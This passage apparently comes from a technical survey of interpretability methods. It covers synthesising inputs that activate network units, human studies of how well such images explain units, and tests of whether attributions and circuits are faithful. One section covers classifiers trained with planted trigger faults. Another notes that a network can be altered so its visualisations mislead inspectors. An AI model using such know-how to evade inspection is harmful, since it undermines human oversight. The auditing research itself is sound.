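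In the hidden layers of transformers, whether the method works can depend on whether the units are neurons or directions, such as sparse autoencoder features. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used integrated gradients to find the six units that contributed most to a classification, then used MACO to synthesise an image that activated all six. When the units were neurons in a vision transformer, the classifier assigned the original class to only 11% of the images. With sparse autoencoder features, it did so for 99%. In the convolutional network ResNet-50, neurons did better than sparse autoencoder features, by 92% to 83%.

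### Restarts and diverse solutions

Gradient ascent finds a local maximum, so the result can depend on the starting point. Suppose a unit computes max(d, c), where d measures how much an image looks like a dog and c how much it looks like a car. If d is larger at the start, the gradient with respect to c is zero, and the search adds only dog features. If one start in ten leads to a car, five independent starts will all miss the car 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

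Olah and colleagues instead optimise several images together and add a term that rewards differences between them. For each image, they compute how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions, which gives a matrix describing the image's style. The extra term is

C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b),

where Gₐ is the matrix for image a and cos is the cosine similarity. One neuron's single picture suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. The diverse pictures included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to fur texture. Dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The extra term can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, merely because they make the images different.

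Comparing activations isn't enough to decide which restart to show. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) synthesised images for a network that predicts human brain activity from video. They ran five restarts of 3,000 steps for each of seven brain regions. They maximised the region's predicted activity minus the average activity elsewhere in the cortex, because maximising the region alone tended to excite many regions at once. They used no image generator, so any faces in the images could not have come from one.

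For a region known to respond to faces, every restart produced features such as eyes, noses or mouths, but the clearest face did not have the highest activation. The preferred image for the region had a predicted activity of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face. An image in colour scored slightly higher, at 0.343, but an overlay of fine pink and teal texture made it harder to read.

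Bladon and Bent recommend inspecting all the restarts to choose a representative picture. They judged clarity by eye, and replaced one of the five face pictures in their published grid with the clearest face from any run. They knew in advance that the region responds to faces. For a unit whose role is unknown, choosing the clearest picture can favour what the researcher expects, so publishing the picture from every restart with its activation is safer.

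### Prompts for language-model units

Gradient ascent doesn't work directly on text, because a prompt is a sequence of tokens and there is nothing halfway between two of them. One workaround is to optimise the embeddings and then replace each with the embedding of the nearest real token, but the resulting prompt may barely activate the unit.

Current methods use the gradient to choose which tokens to try. If W_old is the embedding of the current token at some position and W_new that of a possible replacement, the estimated change in the unit's activation is

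(W_new − W_old)·∂a/∂W_old.

One backward pass gives this estimate for every vocabulary token at every position. Like attribution patching, this method makes a first-order estimate of a large change, so the search has to run the most promising replacements through the model to see which ones increase the unit's activation.

Prompts chosen only for their activation are usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, subtract a fluency penalty and maximise a(t) − λ·H(t), where H(t) is the average of −log p over the tokens in prompt t, and p is the probability that a language model gives each token. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), searches with several values of λ at once:

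1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. Use the gradient of the full objective to shortlist 512 tokens for each position in each prompt.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token swapped for a shortlisted one.
4. Run all 256 copies and keep the best one for each value of λ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, to help the search escape from local maxima.

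The next table shows prompts that the method found for Pythia-12B when the target score was the logit of "dog" minus the highest other logit. The search rejected prompts containing the word "dog". Perplexity is e^H(t), and is about 40 for a typical 12-token stretch of training text.

| Perplexity | Target score | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | −1.58 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
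| 91 | 0.97 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your |
| 208 | 3.24 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 18,840 | 4.62 | canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The |

As with images, higher-scoring prompts are less natural, but they can still be informative. One neuron in Pythia-12B responds to "example" and "i.e.", and Thompson and colleagues found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to combinations such as "ie for example", which would be hard to find in a dataset.

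Results for text also vary between restarts. Over 60 runs on that neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Prompts about examples dominated only above an activation of 5, and many other prompts activated the neuron less strongly. Looking only at the synthesised maximum can therefore miss weaker responses, just as looking only at top-activating examples does.

*ContextBench* (2025) extends EPO by using other language models. One version has a model rewrite the current prompts, while another keeps the tokens that activate the unit most and has a model fill in new text around them.

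*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) searched for prompts that strongly activate sparse autoencoder features in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The starting prompt strongly affected whether the search succeeded, so ADAPT builds its starting prompts by adding likely next tokens and keeping the versions that activate the feature most. It also inserts tokens in the middle of the prompt, because otherwise the search for a feature that fires only on "foo" could end in "foo foo foo", even though a single "foo" after a better context might activate the feature more.

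ADAPT then improves ten prompts over 25 rounds, using either gradient-based swaps or tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. It keeps the prompts in three separate groups so that variations on one good prompt can't replace all the others. Cardoso and colleagues report that ADAPT consistently outperformed EPO and two other methods across layers and types of feature. They configured and ran all four methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

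A run takes about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, so 100,000 features would take about 93 days. A dataset search can record all those features in a single pass, so synthesis is better suited to studying a few chosen units.

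## How well synthesised inputs describe a unit

A synthesised image shows where a unit's activation is highest. Researchers usually want to know how the unit behaves on ordinary images, and they can't learn that from the location of the maximum.

### The same maximum, different behaviour

Suppose x measures how strongly striped an image is, on a scale from 0 to 10, and photographs only range from 0 to 4. Two units respond to stripes as follows:

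a(x) = x

b(x) = ReLU(4 − x) + ReLU(2x − 10)

Both units have their highest activation, 10, at x = 10, so a perfect search produces the same heavily striped image for each. On photographs, however, more stripes raise the first unit's activation and lower the second's, so it would be wrong to call the second a stripe detector.

Adding the input with the lowest activation would separate these two units, because a is lowest at x = 0 and b is lowest between 4 and 5. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) prove in *Don't trust your eyes* that this extra information is not enough in general to predict a unit's activation on a new input. They assume the user knows the inputs with the lowest and highest activation, and both activation values. The user can always guess that the new activation is midway between the two values, and never be wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in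 general, no other way of using the visualisations guarantees a smaller error.

Even linear units have this problem. Take two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and compare the units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both are lowest at (0, 0), with an activation of 0, and highest at (1, 1), with an activation of 1. But at (1, 0) the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. The table shows what a user has to know in advance for a guarantee:

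| What the user knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation approximately? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| Its activation changes at a known, limited rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is linear in several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear in one input | Yes | Yes |
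| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The result for linear units depends on how the search limits the image. Geirhos and colleagues limit only the range of each pixel. If the search instead penalises the image's L2 norm, the image that maximises a linear unit is a scaled copy of the unit's weights, so the two units above would produce different images.

The theorem also concerns the worst case and requires good predictions for every possible input, including noise that nobody would show the network. Top-activating photographs don't guarantee such predictions either, because a unit's activation on a few inputs does not determine its activation on the rest. Experiments are needed to measure how much people learn about real networks from each kind of image.

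### Predicting which image activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people understood channels in GoogLeNet. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. These were either photographs from ImageNet or images synthesised with the frequency-space method of Olah and colleagues. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and picked the one they thought activated it strongly. With two choices, guessing would be right half the time.

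| Experiment | Examples shown | Accuracy with synthetic examples | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 participants | 9 strongest, 9 weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 participants | 9 strongest, 9 weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 participants | 1 strongest | 64% | 73% |

Participants who saw no examples performed close to chance, so the synthetic images helped, but photographs helped more. In the first experiment, people who answered correctly were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. People who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. Accuracy was slightly higher for channels chosen for their clear visualisations than for channels chosen at random, but the difference was not significant.

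The test favours photographs in one respect because the images to be judged are also photographs from the extremes of the range. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mainly want to explain how a network handles natural inputs. This is a good reason to prefer photographs for that purpose, but the experiment can't show which kind of example better describes a unit's response to unusual inputs.

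Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task on 767 units from nine image models, with more than 1,900 crowd workers. Accuracy was about 80% with photographs, and it was lower with synthetic images for every model. Synthetic images helped more for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for its ordinary version, but still less than photographs did.

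A slightly harder version of the task, run on two of the models, used test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images, and it also fell sharply when they were photographs. The examples were the same as before, so participants had mostly learned what the unit does at its extremes.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

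Supporters of feature visualisation argue that it separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears alongside the cause. Photographs of dogs usually show the eyes and the rest of the face together. If a synthesised image shows only eyes, this suggests the eyes alone activate the unit.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people gain this kind of understanding. Their task, again with channels of GoogLeNet, worked as follows:

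1. Take a photograph that strongly activates the channel.
2. Make one copy with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered, at the position that lowers the activation most.
3. Make another copy with the square at the position that leaves the activation highest.
4. Ask the participant which copy activates the channel more.

Of five groups of 50 crowd workers, one saw synthetic images, one saw photographs, one saw a mixture, one saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, and one saw no examples. Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with the other three kinds of example, and 60% with no examples. Only the difference from the group without examples was statistically significant.

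Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. Two simple rules that ignore the channel were each right 63% of the time. One is to always choose the copy that hides less of the main object, and the other is to always choose the copy whose square covers the area with less contrast. The examples therefore added only about four percentage points to what a person could achieve with either rule.

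The result is evidence against the claim that synthetic images give people a better understanding of what activates a unit than photographs do. It doesn't settle whether they help with finer distinctions, such as between a dog's eyes and its nose, because a large square can cover both at once.

### Comparing how the network processes the two kinds of image

Synthetic images might be poor guides to natural ones because the network processes them differently. Geirhos and colleagues check this with the class logits of GoogLeNet, where the correct meaning of each unit is known. At every layer, they compute the rank correlation between the activations for

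- two photographs of the same class,
- photographs of two different classes,
- a photograph and a visualisation of the same class.

They then rescale the third correlation into a score, where 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as two photographs of different classes. For example, if the three correlations at some layer were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.34, the score would be (0.34 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.2.

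Through the first two-thirds of the network, the score was roughly 0, meaning that the activations for a photograph of a cat were about as similar to those for a photograph of a pizza as to those for the cat visualisation. The similarity rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

This conclusion is somewhat too strong. A visualisation that isolates the cause of an activation leaves out the grass and the sofa, so units that respond to backgrounds should behave differently on it than on photographs. But some of the layers that failed the check respond to object parts, which a visualisation of a cat should share with photographs of cats. The result is a good reason not to assume the units active on a visualisation also produce the activation on photographs. It covers one network and one visualisation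 method, and passing the check would not prove that a method is trustworthy.

Geirhos and colleagues also show that anyone who can modify a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images.

### Finding planted faults

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether synthesised images help people find faults whose cause the researchers already know. They trained an image classifier to make 12 specific mistakes, each set off by a trigger. The triggers were of three types:

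- Patches: a smiley face pasted anywhere in the image makes the classifier answer "bullfrog".
- Styles: redrawing the image in the style of jaguar fur makes it answer "vizsla", a breed of dog.
- Natural objects: a fork in the photograph makes it more likely to answer "cicada".

They applied nine methods to the class that each trigger produces, and kept ten images per method and trigger. A different group of 100 people judged each method by choosing the trigger from eight options. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. The frequency-space method of Olah and colleagues did not convincingly succeed. Visualising hidden neurons associated with the class worked less well than visualising the class logit, and no method reliably revealed the style triggers.

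Some of the best methods search for a patch that makes the classifier give the wrong answer when pasted into other images. This objective suits the task better than maximising the logit. Suppose the cicada logit is 10c + 3f, where c and f are the shares of the image taken up by cicadas and forks. The image that maximises it is full of cicadas, so it doesn't reveal that forks also raise the logit. A search for a patch that makes the classifier label other images "cicada", with a penalty for resembling a cicada, can find the fork.

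*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later competition in which one team ran into this problem. The team found that maximising the logit tended to hide the planted triggers behind the class's ordinary features, and switched to another objective. Their method, Prototype Generation, uses only weak restrictions so that its images activate the network more naturally. The method identified three of four secret object triggers.

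Two other teams identified all four. One also set a new record on the original faults by training an image generator to draw the patches. The other ranked words by how sensitive the class was to the concepts they named, without synthesising any images. Style triggers remained hard to find, and both teams compared the faulty network with a clean one, which people looking for an unknown fault in a real system often don't have.

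These tests are in some ways easier than real debugging. Planted triggers tend to have unusually strong effects, and participants only had to recognise the right answer from a list. Casper and colleagues also caution that a poor result on 12 faults is not enough to prove a method useless.

### What synthesis can still contribute

The planted faults also show that synthesis can find triggers that are missing from a dataset. If no available image contains the smiley face, ranking the images won't reveal that it triggers the fault, but a synthesised patch might. Synthesis has the same advantage in text, where the search for prompts that activate a neuron found the misspelling "exmaple".

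An image that seems to isolate a cause is also useful for forming hypotheses. If the visualisation shows only eyes, a researcher can take photographs of dogs, cover the eyes in one copy of each and the rest of the face in another, and measure the unit's activation on both. The measurement is evidence even if the visualisation was misleading. Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualisations to explore but not to confirm, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples.

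Combining photographs with synthetic images doesn't guarantee better predictions. In the occlusion experiment, a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images did no better than either kind alone. In the first test with planted faults, showing the images from all nine methods together gave the best average result, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Two recent studies found that synthetic images agreed with dataset examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) synthesised images for directions that represent six concepts, such as "car" and "horse", and reported that the images matched the patterns in typical dataset examples. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) synthesised images for sparse autoencoder features in a diffusion model. For one feature, both the synthetic images and the dataset examples showed human figures.

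That feature was most often active around three of the steps. The synthetic images showed figures at two of these steps and were plain at the third. The search reached its highest activation, 6.7, at the one of the three where the feature was least often among the most active features. So the highest activation a search can reach is a poor guide to how often a feature is active in normal use.

### Newer methods and the tests they have faced

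Several newer methods aim for more natural images. Zhou and colleagues, who guide a diffusion model with a feature's activation, argue that even a search that penalises unrealistic images can end at an untypical one. In random noise with 10,000 independent, normally distributed pixel values of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for example, the single most likely image is uniform grey. But almost every image drawn at random has a length, as a vector, close to √10,000 = 100, while the grey image has length 0. They therefore draw samples instead of looking for one best image.

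Four people and two AI models described what each set of images had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. The sets covered 100 features of the image model DINOv3. The methods were tuned to produce similar activations.

| Method | Human raters | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer, which optimises a text prompt | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
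| Zhou and colleagues' method | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

The raters' descriptions also agreed more closely for the new method. But clear images and consistent descriptions don't show that the descriptions are correct. A diffusion model can make almost any set of images look coherent, and the ratings don't measure whether a person could predict the feature's activation on a new photograph. The comparison also leaves out top-activating photographs, which did better than synthetic images in the earlier prediction experiments.

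## Tests of whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the input or the network. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) split this into two conditions in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper about their own company's model. Agreement means the change the attribution predicts is within a chosen tolerance of the measured change. Validity means the network's training prepared it for the kind of change the researcher makes.

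Suppose an attribution predicts that removing a word will lower the score by 0.8, and the measured drop is 0.7. The prediction is close, but if researchers replaced the word with something absent from the training data, the measured drop may only reflect how the network responds to unfamiliar inputs. According to the impossibility theorem, completeness and linearity don't guarantee that predicted and measured drops agree, so researchers have to test whether they do.

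### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a weaker requirement: if the network changes completely, its explanations should change too. Their main test has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution map of an image for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random values and compute the map again.
3. Work down through the network in the same way until every layer is random.
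4. Compare each map with the original, using rank correlation and measures of image similarity.

A second test trains a new network on the training images with their labels shuffled. The network can reach over 95% accuracy on these images only by memorising them, so it learns nothing about what the classes look like. Its attribution maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

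The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM sharpened with it each gave the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. This fits Nie and Zhang's argument that guided backpropagation mostly recovers the input image.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. If it did, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. If it used absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The maps stayed similar because both methods multiply by the input, which doesn't change. For example, suppose three pixels have values of 0, 1 and 10, and their gradients are 1, 2 and −1 in the trained network and −2,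 −1 and 1 in the randomized one. Gradient times input gives 0, 2 and −10 for the trained network and 0, −1 and 10 for the randomized one. The nonzero attributions have opposite signs, but a heatmap of absolute values ranks the pixels in the same order for both networks.

Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it is correct. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would also pass.

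A method can also fail the test because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a random network's map that outlines the digit will resemble the correct map, whatever the method. When they instead trained a network to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half deleted, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks.

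Their evidence is a set of example images compared by eye, but one clear example is enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to the weights. The method still blocks negative signals and so hides evidence against a class.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion tests whether the highest-ranked pixels matter. The researcher replaces pixels with a fill-in value, starting with the highest attribution, and records the model's score after each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's score against the share of pixels replaced. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so a small area is better. Insertion starts from an image made only of the fill-in value and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. A good ranking then makes the curve rise early, so a large area is better.

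Suppose F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, all three inputs equal 1, and deleted inputs are set to 0. Deleting x₁, then x₂, then x₃ gives scores of 6, 3, 1 and 0. If these scores are divided by the original score and plotted against the fraction of inputs deleted, the area under the straight lines joining them is 0.39. The reverse order gives scores of 6, 5, 3 and 0, and an area of 0.61.

With a real photograph, the score may also fall because the altered image looks unnatural. This objection led Sundararajan and colleagues to rely on axioms. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar objection from Hooker and colleagues and shows that the fill-in value also affects which attribution method ranks highest.

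In the investment example, the first investment contributes more to the predicted capital, but the second has the steeper slope. A method that ranks the first investment higher therefore scores better on a test that fills in zeros, but worse on one that makes equal changes to both. Picard and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models. Gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the test fills in zeros. If it adds uniform noise to the pixels instead, the methods with the best possible score are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

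The same instability appeared in the image classifier ResNet-50, where Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of methods by deletion score changed a lot with the fill-in value. The ranking by insertion score was more stable across 11 fill-in values, but that was because about 80% of the score accumulated while the image was still off-distribution, judging by how far its activations were from those of ordinary images. Insertion therefore favors methods that quickly make the image look normal again. Deletion accumulated 80% of its score before the images became that unusual.

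Picard and colleagues found that none of the fill-in values they tested, including those from an image-completion model, removed information without producing unusual images. With most of these values, the network confidently recognised a class in an image that contained only the fill. As an alternative, they used MACO to synthesise an image that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero, and they report that it better balances removing information with staying close to normal images.

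Some language models have a natural replacement for a removed word. Madsen and colleagues trained their model to reconstruct text in which a mask token replaces some of the words, so an input with a masked word resembles its training data. Most language models are trained on complete text and have no such token.

### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with unfamiliar images by training a new network on them:

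1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image with a fixed value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network is trained on inputs containing the fill-in value, so a drop in accuracy is better evidence that useful information was removed. But the attributions describe the original network. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution ranks the first pixel highest, but removing it doesn't reduce accuracy because the new network can learn to use the second. ROAR would then give a correct explanation a poor score.

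The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a method always removes a bird-shaped region from pictures of birds, the retrained network can recognise birds by the gap. A good ROAR score therefore shows that the removed pixels carried information that was hard to replace. This is useful for choosing what data to collect, but less so for explaining one trained network.

### Holding the retained information fixed

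Tests for language models have a similar problem when they use attributions as probabilities. Soft-NS and Soft-NC are an earlier pair of metrics that do this. In Soft-NS, a word with an attribution of 0.9 has a 90% chance of keeping its embedding, which is otherwise set to zero. The metric measures how well the kept words preserve the model's next-word probabilities. Soft-NC uses the same probabilities to remove words and measures how much the prediction changes.

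Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that methods that give words higher scores on average keep more words, which raises their Soft-NS score whether or not they keep the right ones. On film reviews with a Llama model, random attributions kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18, and the random attributions had the better Soft-NS score (0.132 compared with 0.089).

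The correction raises each method's attributions to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of words and sᵢ is the attribution of word i. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The rankings are the same, but the first method keeps 1.5 words on average and the second 1.07. The second set of scores is the square of the first, so after the correction both methods keep each word with the same probability.

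Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured the area under the curve. On both language models they tested, every method beat random attributions at preserving the prediction, averaged over five datasets. The results for removal were much weaker. On one model, integrated gradients and random attributions both scored 0.499, and on one sentiment dataset random attributions scored best. But Huang and Chan ran integrated gradients with only 16 steps, while other work on language models needed 500 or more.

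Their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average removal score on both models. On one of them, it would have ranked fourth of nine without a single question-answering dataset that had unusually large scores. The metric divides each change by the effect of setting every embedding to zero, so scores can become very large when that effect is small. Inputs with some embeddings set to zero are still unlike ordinary text.

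### Tasks with known answers

A researcher who builds the task can know in advance which inputs matter. Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always labeled the pair by the object from a fixed group of five classes, which included espresso. A network can do well only by using that object. Their network was right about 77% of the time, and in the examples they show, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object. When the network had not been trained on this task, the maps highlighted both objects.

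These tests can miss errors that matter in other settings. An object that fills half the picture is easy to find, and the test doesn't check whether the sizes or signs of the attributions are right. The network may also solve the task in an unexpected way, for example by using the background of the espresso photographs. Earlier tests with planted faults had a similar limitation, because the triggers were stronger than most real causes.

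Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used known equations instead. The Lorenz-63 system is a simple chaotic model derived from the study of heated fluids, with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

They trained a small network to predict the three values 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). The equations also give the exact slope of each future value with respect to each current one. From these slopes, they computed a reference answer for each of three families of methods:

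| Family | Reference answer from the equations |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The slopes themselves |
| Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation | Each slope times the current value |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | The slopes averaged along a path from the mean state, times the distance from it |

The comparison of each method with each reference used four measures: whether the signs matched, whether the most influential variable matched, the rank order of the three variables, and the correlation between the sizes. Leaving aside one variant of relevance propagation that ignores negative contributions, the correlation between sizes was 0.86 to 0.99 when a method was compared with its own family's reference and 0.19 to 0.33 when it was compared with another family's. Agreement on signs differed less, at 0.90 to 1.00 for the same family and 0.65 to 0.76 for another. A correctly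 calculated gradient map can therefore look wrong when it is tested against contributions.

The explanations often agreed least with the equations where the network's forecasts were best. Small errors hardly grow in the calm parts of the system, so a network can forecast well there even if its slopes are wrong. A gradient map gives the network's exact slopes, so any gap between the map and the equations is an error of the network, not the method. For the other methods, the gap can combine errors of the network and errors of the explanation.

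The exact references also require knowing the equations. Higgs and colleagues note that references for realistic weather models would only be approximate, and that changing one weather variable while holding the others fixed can produce a physically impossible state.

### Ranking methods by intervention

Activation patching directly tests explanations of units inside a language model on ordinary tasks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) has two parts and covers four tasks and five models.

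One part of the benchmark ranks methods for finding circuits. Each method scores the model's components, and the benchmark measures how faithfully the highest-scoring ones reproduce the model's behaviour. The final score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on the benchmark. This test is the counterpart of insertion, with components instead of pixels. The best results came from attribution methods and from mask optimisation, which trains switches that decide which components to keep. In the competition, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects also worked well.

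The other part compares methods for finding where a model stores a chosen variable, such as which city a prompt is about. The researcher changes the variable there and checks whether the output changes as expected. Distributed alignment search, which learns suitable directions with supervision, did best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. This is evidence against using them to locate a variable the researcher has already named, but the test doesn't measure how useful they are for discovering variables nobody had thought of.

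As with GIM, success at finding circuits doesn't mean that a method's scores for individual heads are accurate. The ranking is still the best available evidence that attribution helps locate circuits.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still change when the researcher collects new prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG. They made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and ran the whole search on each. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits of 100 edges share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or a third.

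Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching every edge in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task and found that it varied widely from prompt to prompt. Estimating these effects with gradients added more variation. Selecting a fixed set of edges then turned small differences in score into different circuits.

Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.12 and 0.10, and each effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the weaker edge has the higher measured average about 39% of the time. A circuit with room for only one of them will therefore often include the wrong one, even though the effect on each prompt was measured exactly.

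Méloux and colleagues also varied the prompt wording, the replacement values and how scores were combined, and found that the circuits were highly unstable under nearly every kind of variation. They recommend routinely resampling the data and reporting how much the circuits change.

The instability may partly reflect real differences in how the model handles different prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates three kinds of variation.

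The paper reports that CEAP, an improved version of EAP-IG, makes circuits much more stable across new prompts of the same type. Rephrased prompts still give different circuits because the model tends to process different templates through different components, so a better estimate can't remove that variation. The third kind of variation is between prompts for a single circuit, which can work well on average but score very badly on some of them. The paper calls this largely harmless and often traces it to how the score is defined.

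### Steering sparse autoencoder features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attributions to sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small. They trained two small classifiers, one linear and one nonlinear, to predict from the features whether a film review was positive. They used SHAP and integrated gradients to score how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output. They then intervened on GPT-2 by raising one feature at a time at the last token, and measured the change in its logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

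The table gives the rank correlations between attributions and measured effects over 116 features. Importance ignores signs, and direction keeps them.

| Classifier and method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, SHAP or integrated gradients | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear, raw weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Nonlinear, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Nonlinear, integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

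SHAP and integrated gradients had weak but statistically significant correlations with importance, and neither significantly predicted direction. In the nonlinear classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated better with each other (0.42 to 0.80). Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they correctly predict the effects of an intervention.

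The result for direction is weaker evidence against the attributions than it appears. For the linear classifier, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its mean activation on 2,000 test reviews and on 100 reference reviews. Both sets are random samples of the same data, so the size and sign of this difference are mostly sampling noise, and even a perfect description of the classifier would fail the test. The raw weights don't include this difference, which probably explains why they predicted direction better.

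The attributions also describe the classifiers, whereas the intervention acts on GPT-2. A feature can help a classifier recognise a positive review without affecting GPT-2's next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison to find out whether the attributions reveal anything about the language model. The low correlations are a reason for caution about using classifiers to study GPT-2, but they are weaker evidence about attributions of GPT-2's own logits.

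In another test, they edited sentences so that they knew what caused the change in sentiment. When they added a clause that expressed sentiment, the attributions ranked a feature whose activation had changed above a randomly chosen one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the figure was 52%, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. All these results come from one model, one layer and one task.

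### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of a model's 1,000 attention heads make it prefer "Paris" to "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". The following protocol combines a fast estimate with enough exact measurements to show how far to trust it:

1. Fix the question. The target score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", averaged over 200 pairs of prompts about landmarks.
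2. Fix the intervention. Replace one head's output in the Eiffel Tower run with its value from the Colosseum run, and let later layers recompute. Choose a tolerance, here 0.1, before looking at any results.
3. Score all the heads with attribution patching in the same direction, and keep the signs.
4. Measure the 50 heads with the largest estimates exactly, using activation patching.
5. Pick 100 of the other 950 heads at random and measure them exactly too.
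6. Report the disagreement separately for the two groups.

This takes 150 patched runs per pair of prompts instead of 1,000. Invented results might look like this:

| Group | Correct sign | Estimate within 0.1 of the measured effect | Measured effect larger than 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 largest estimates | 46 | 38 | 12 |
| 100 random others | 71 | 97 | 1 |

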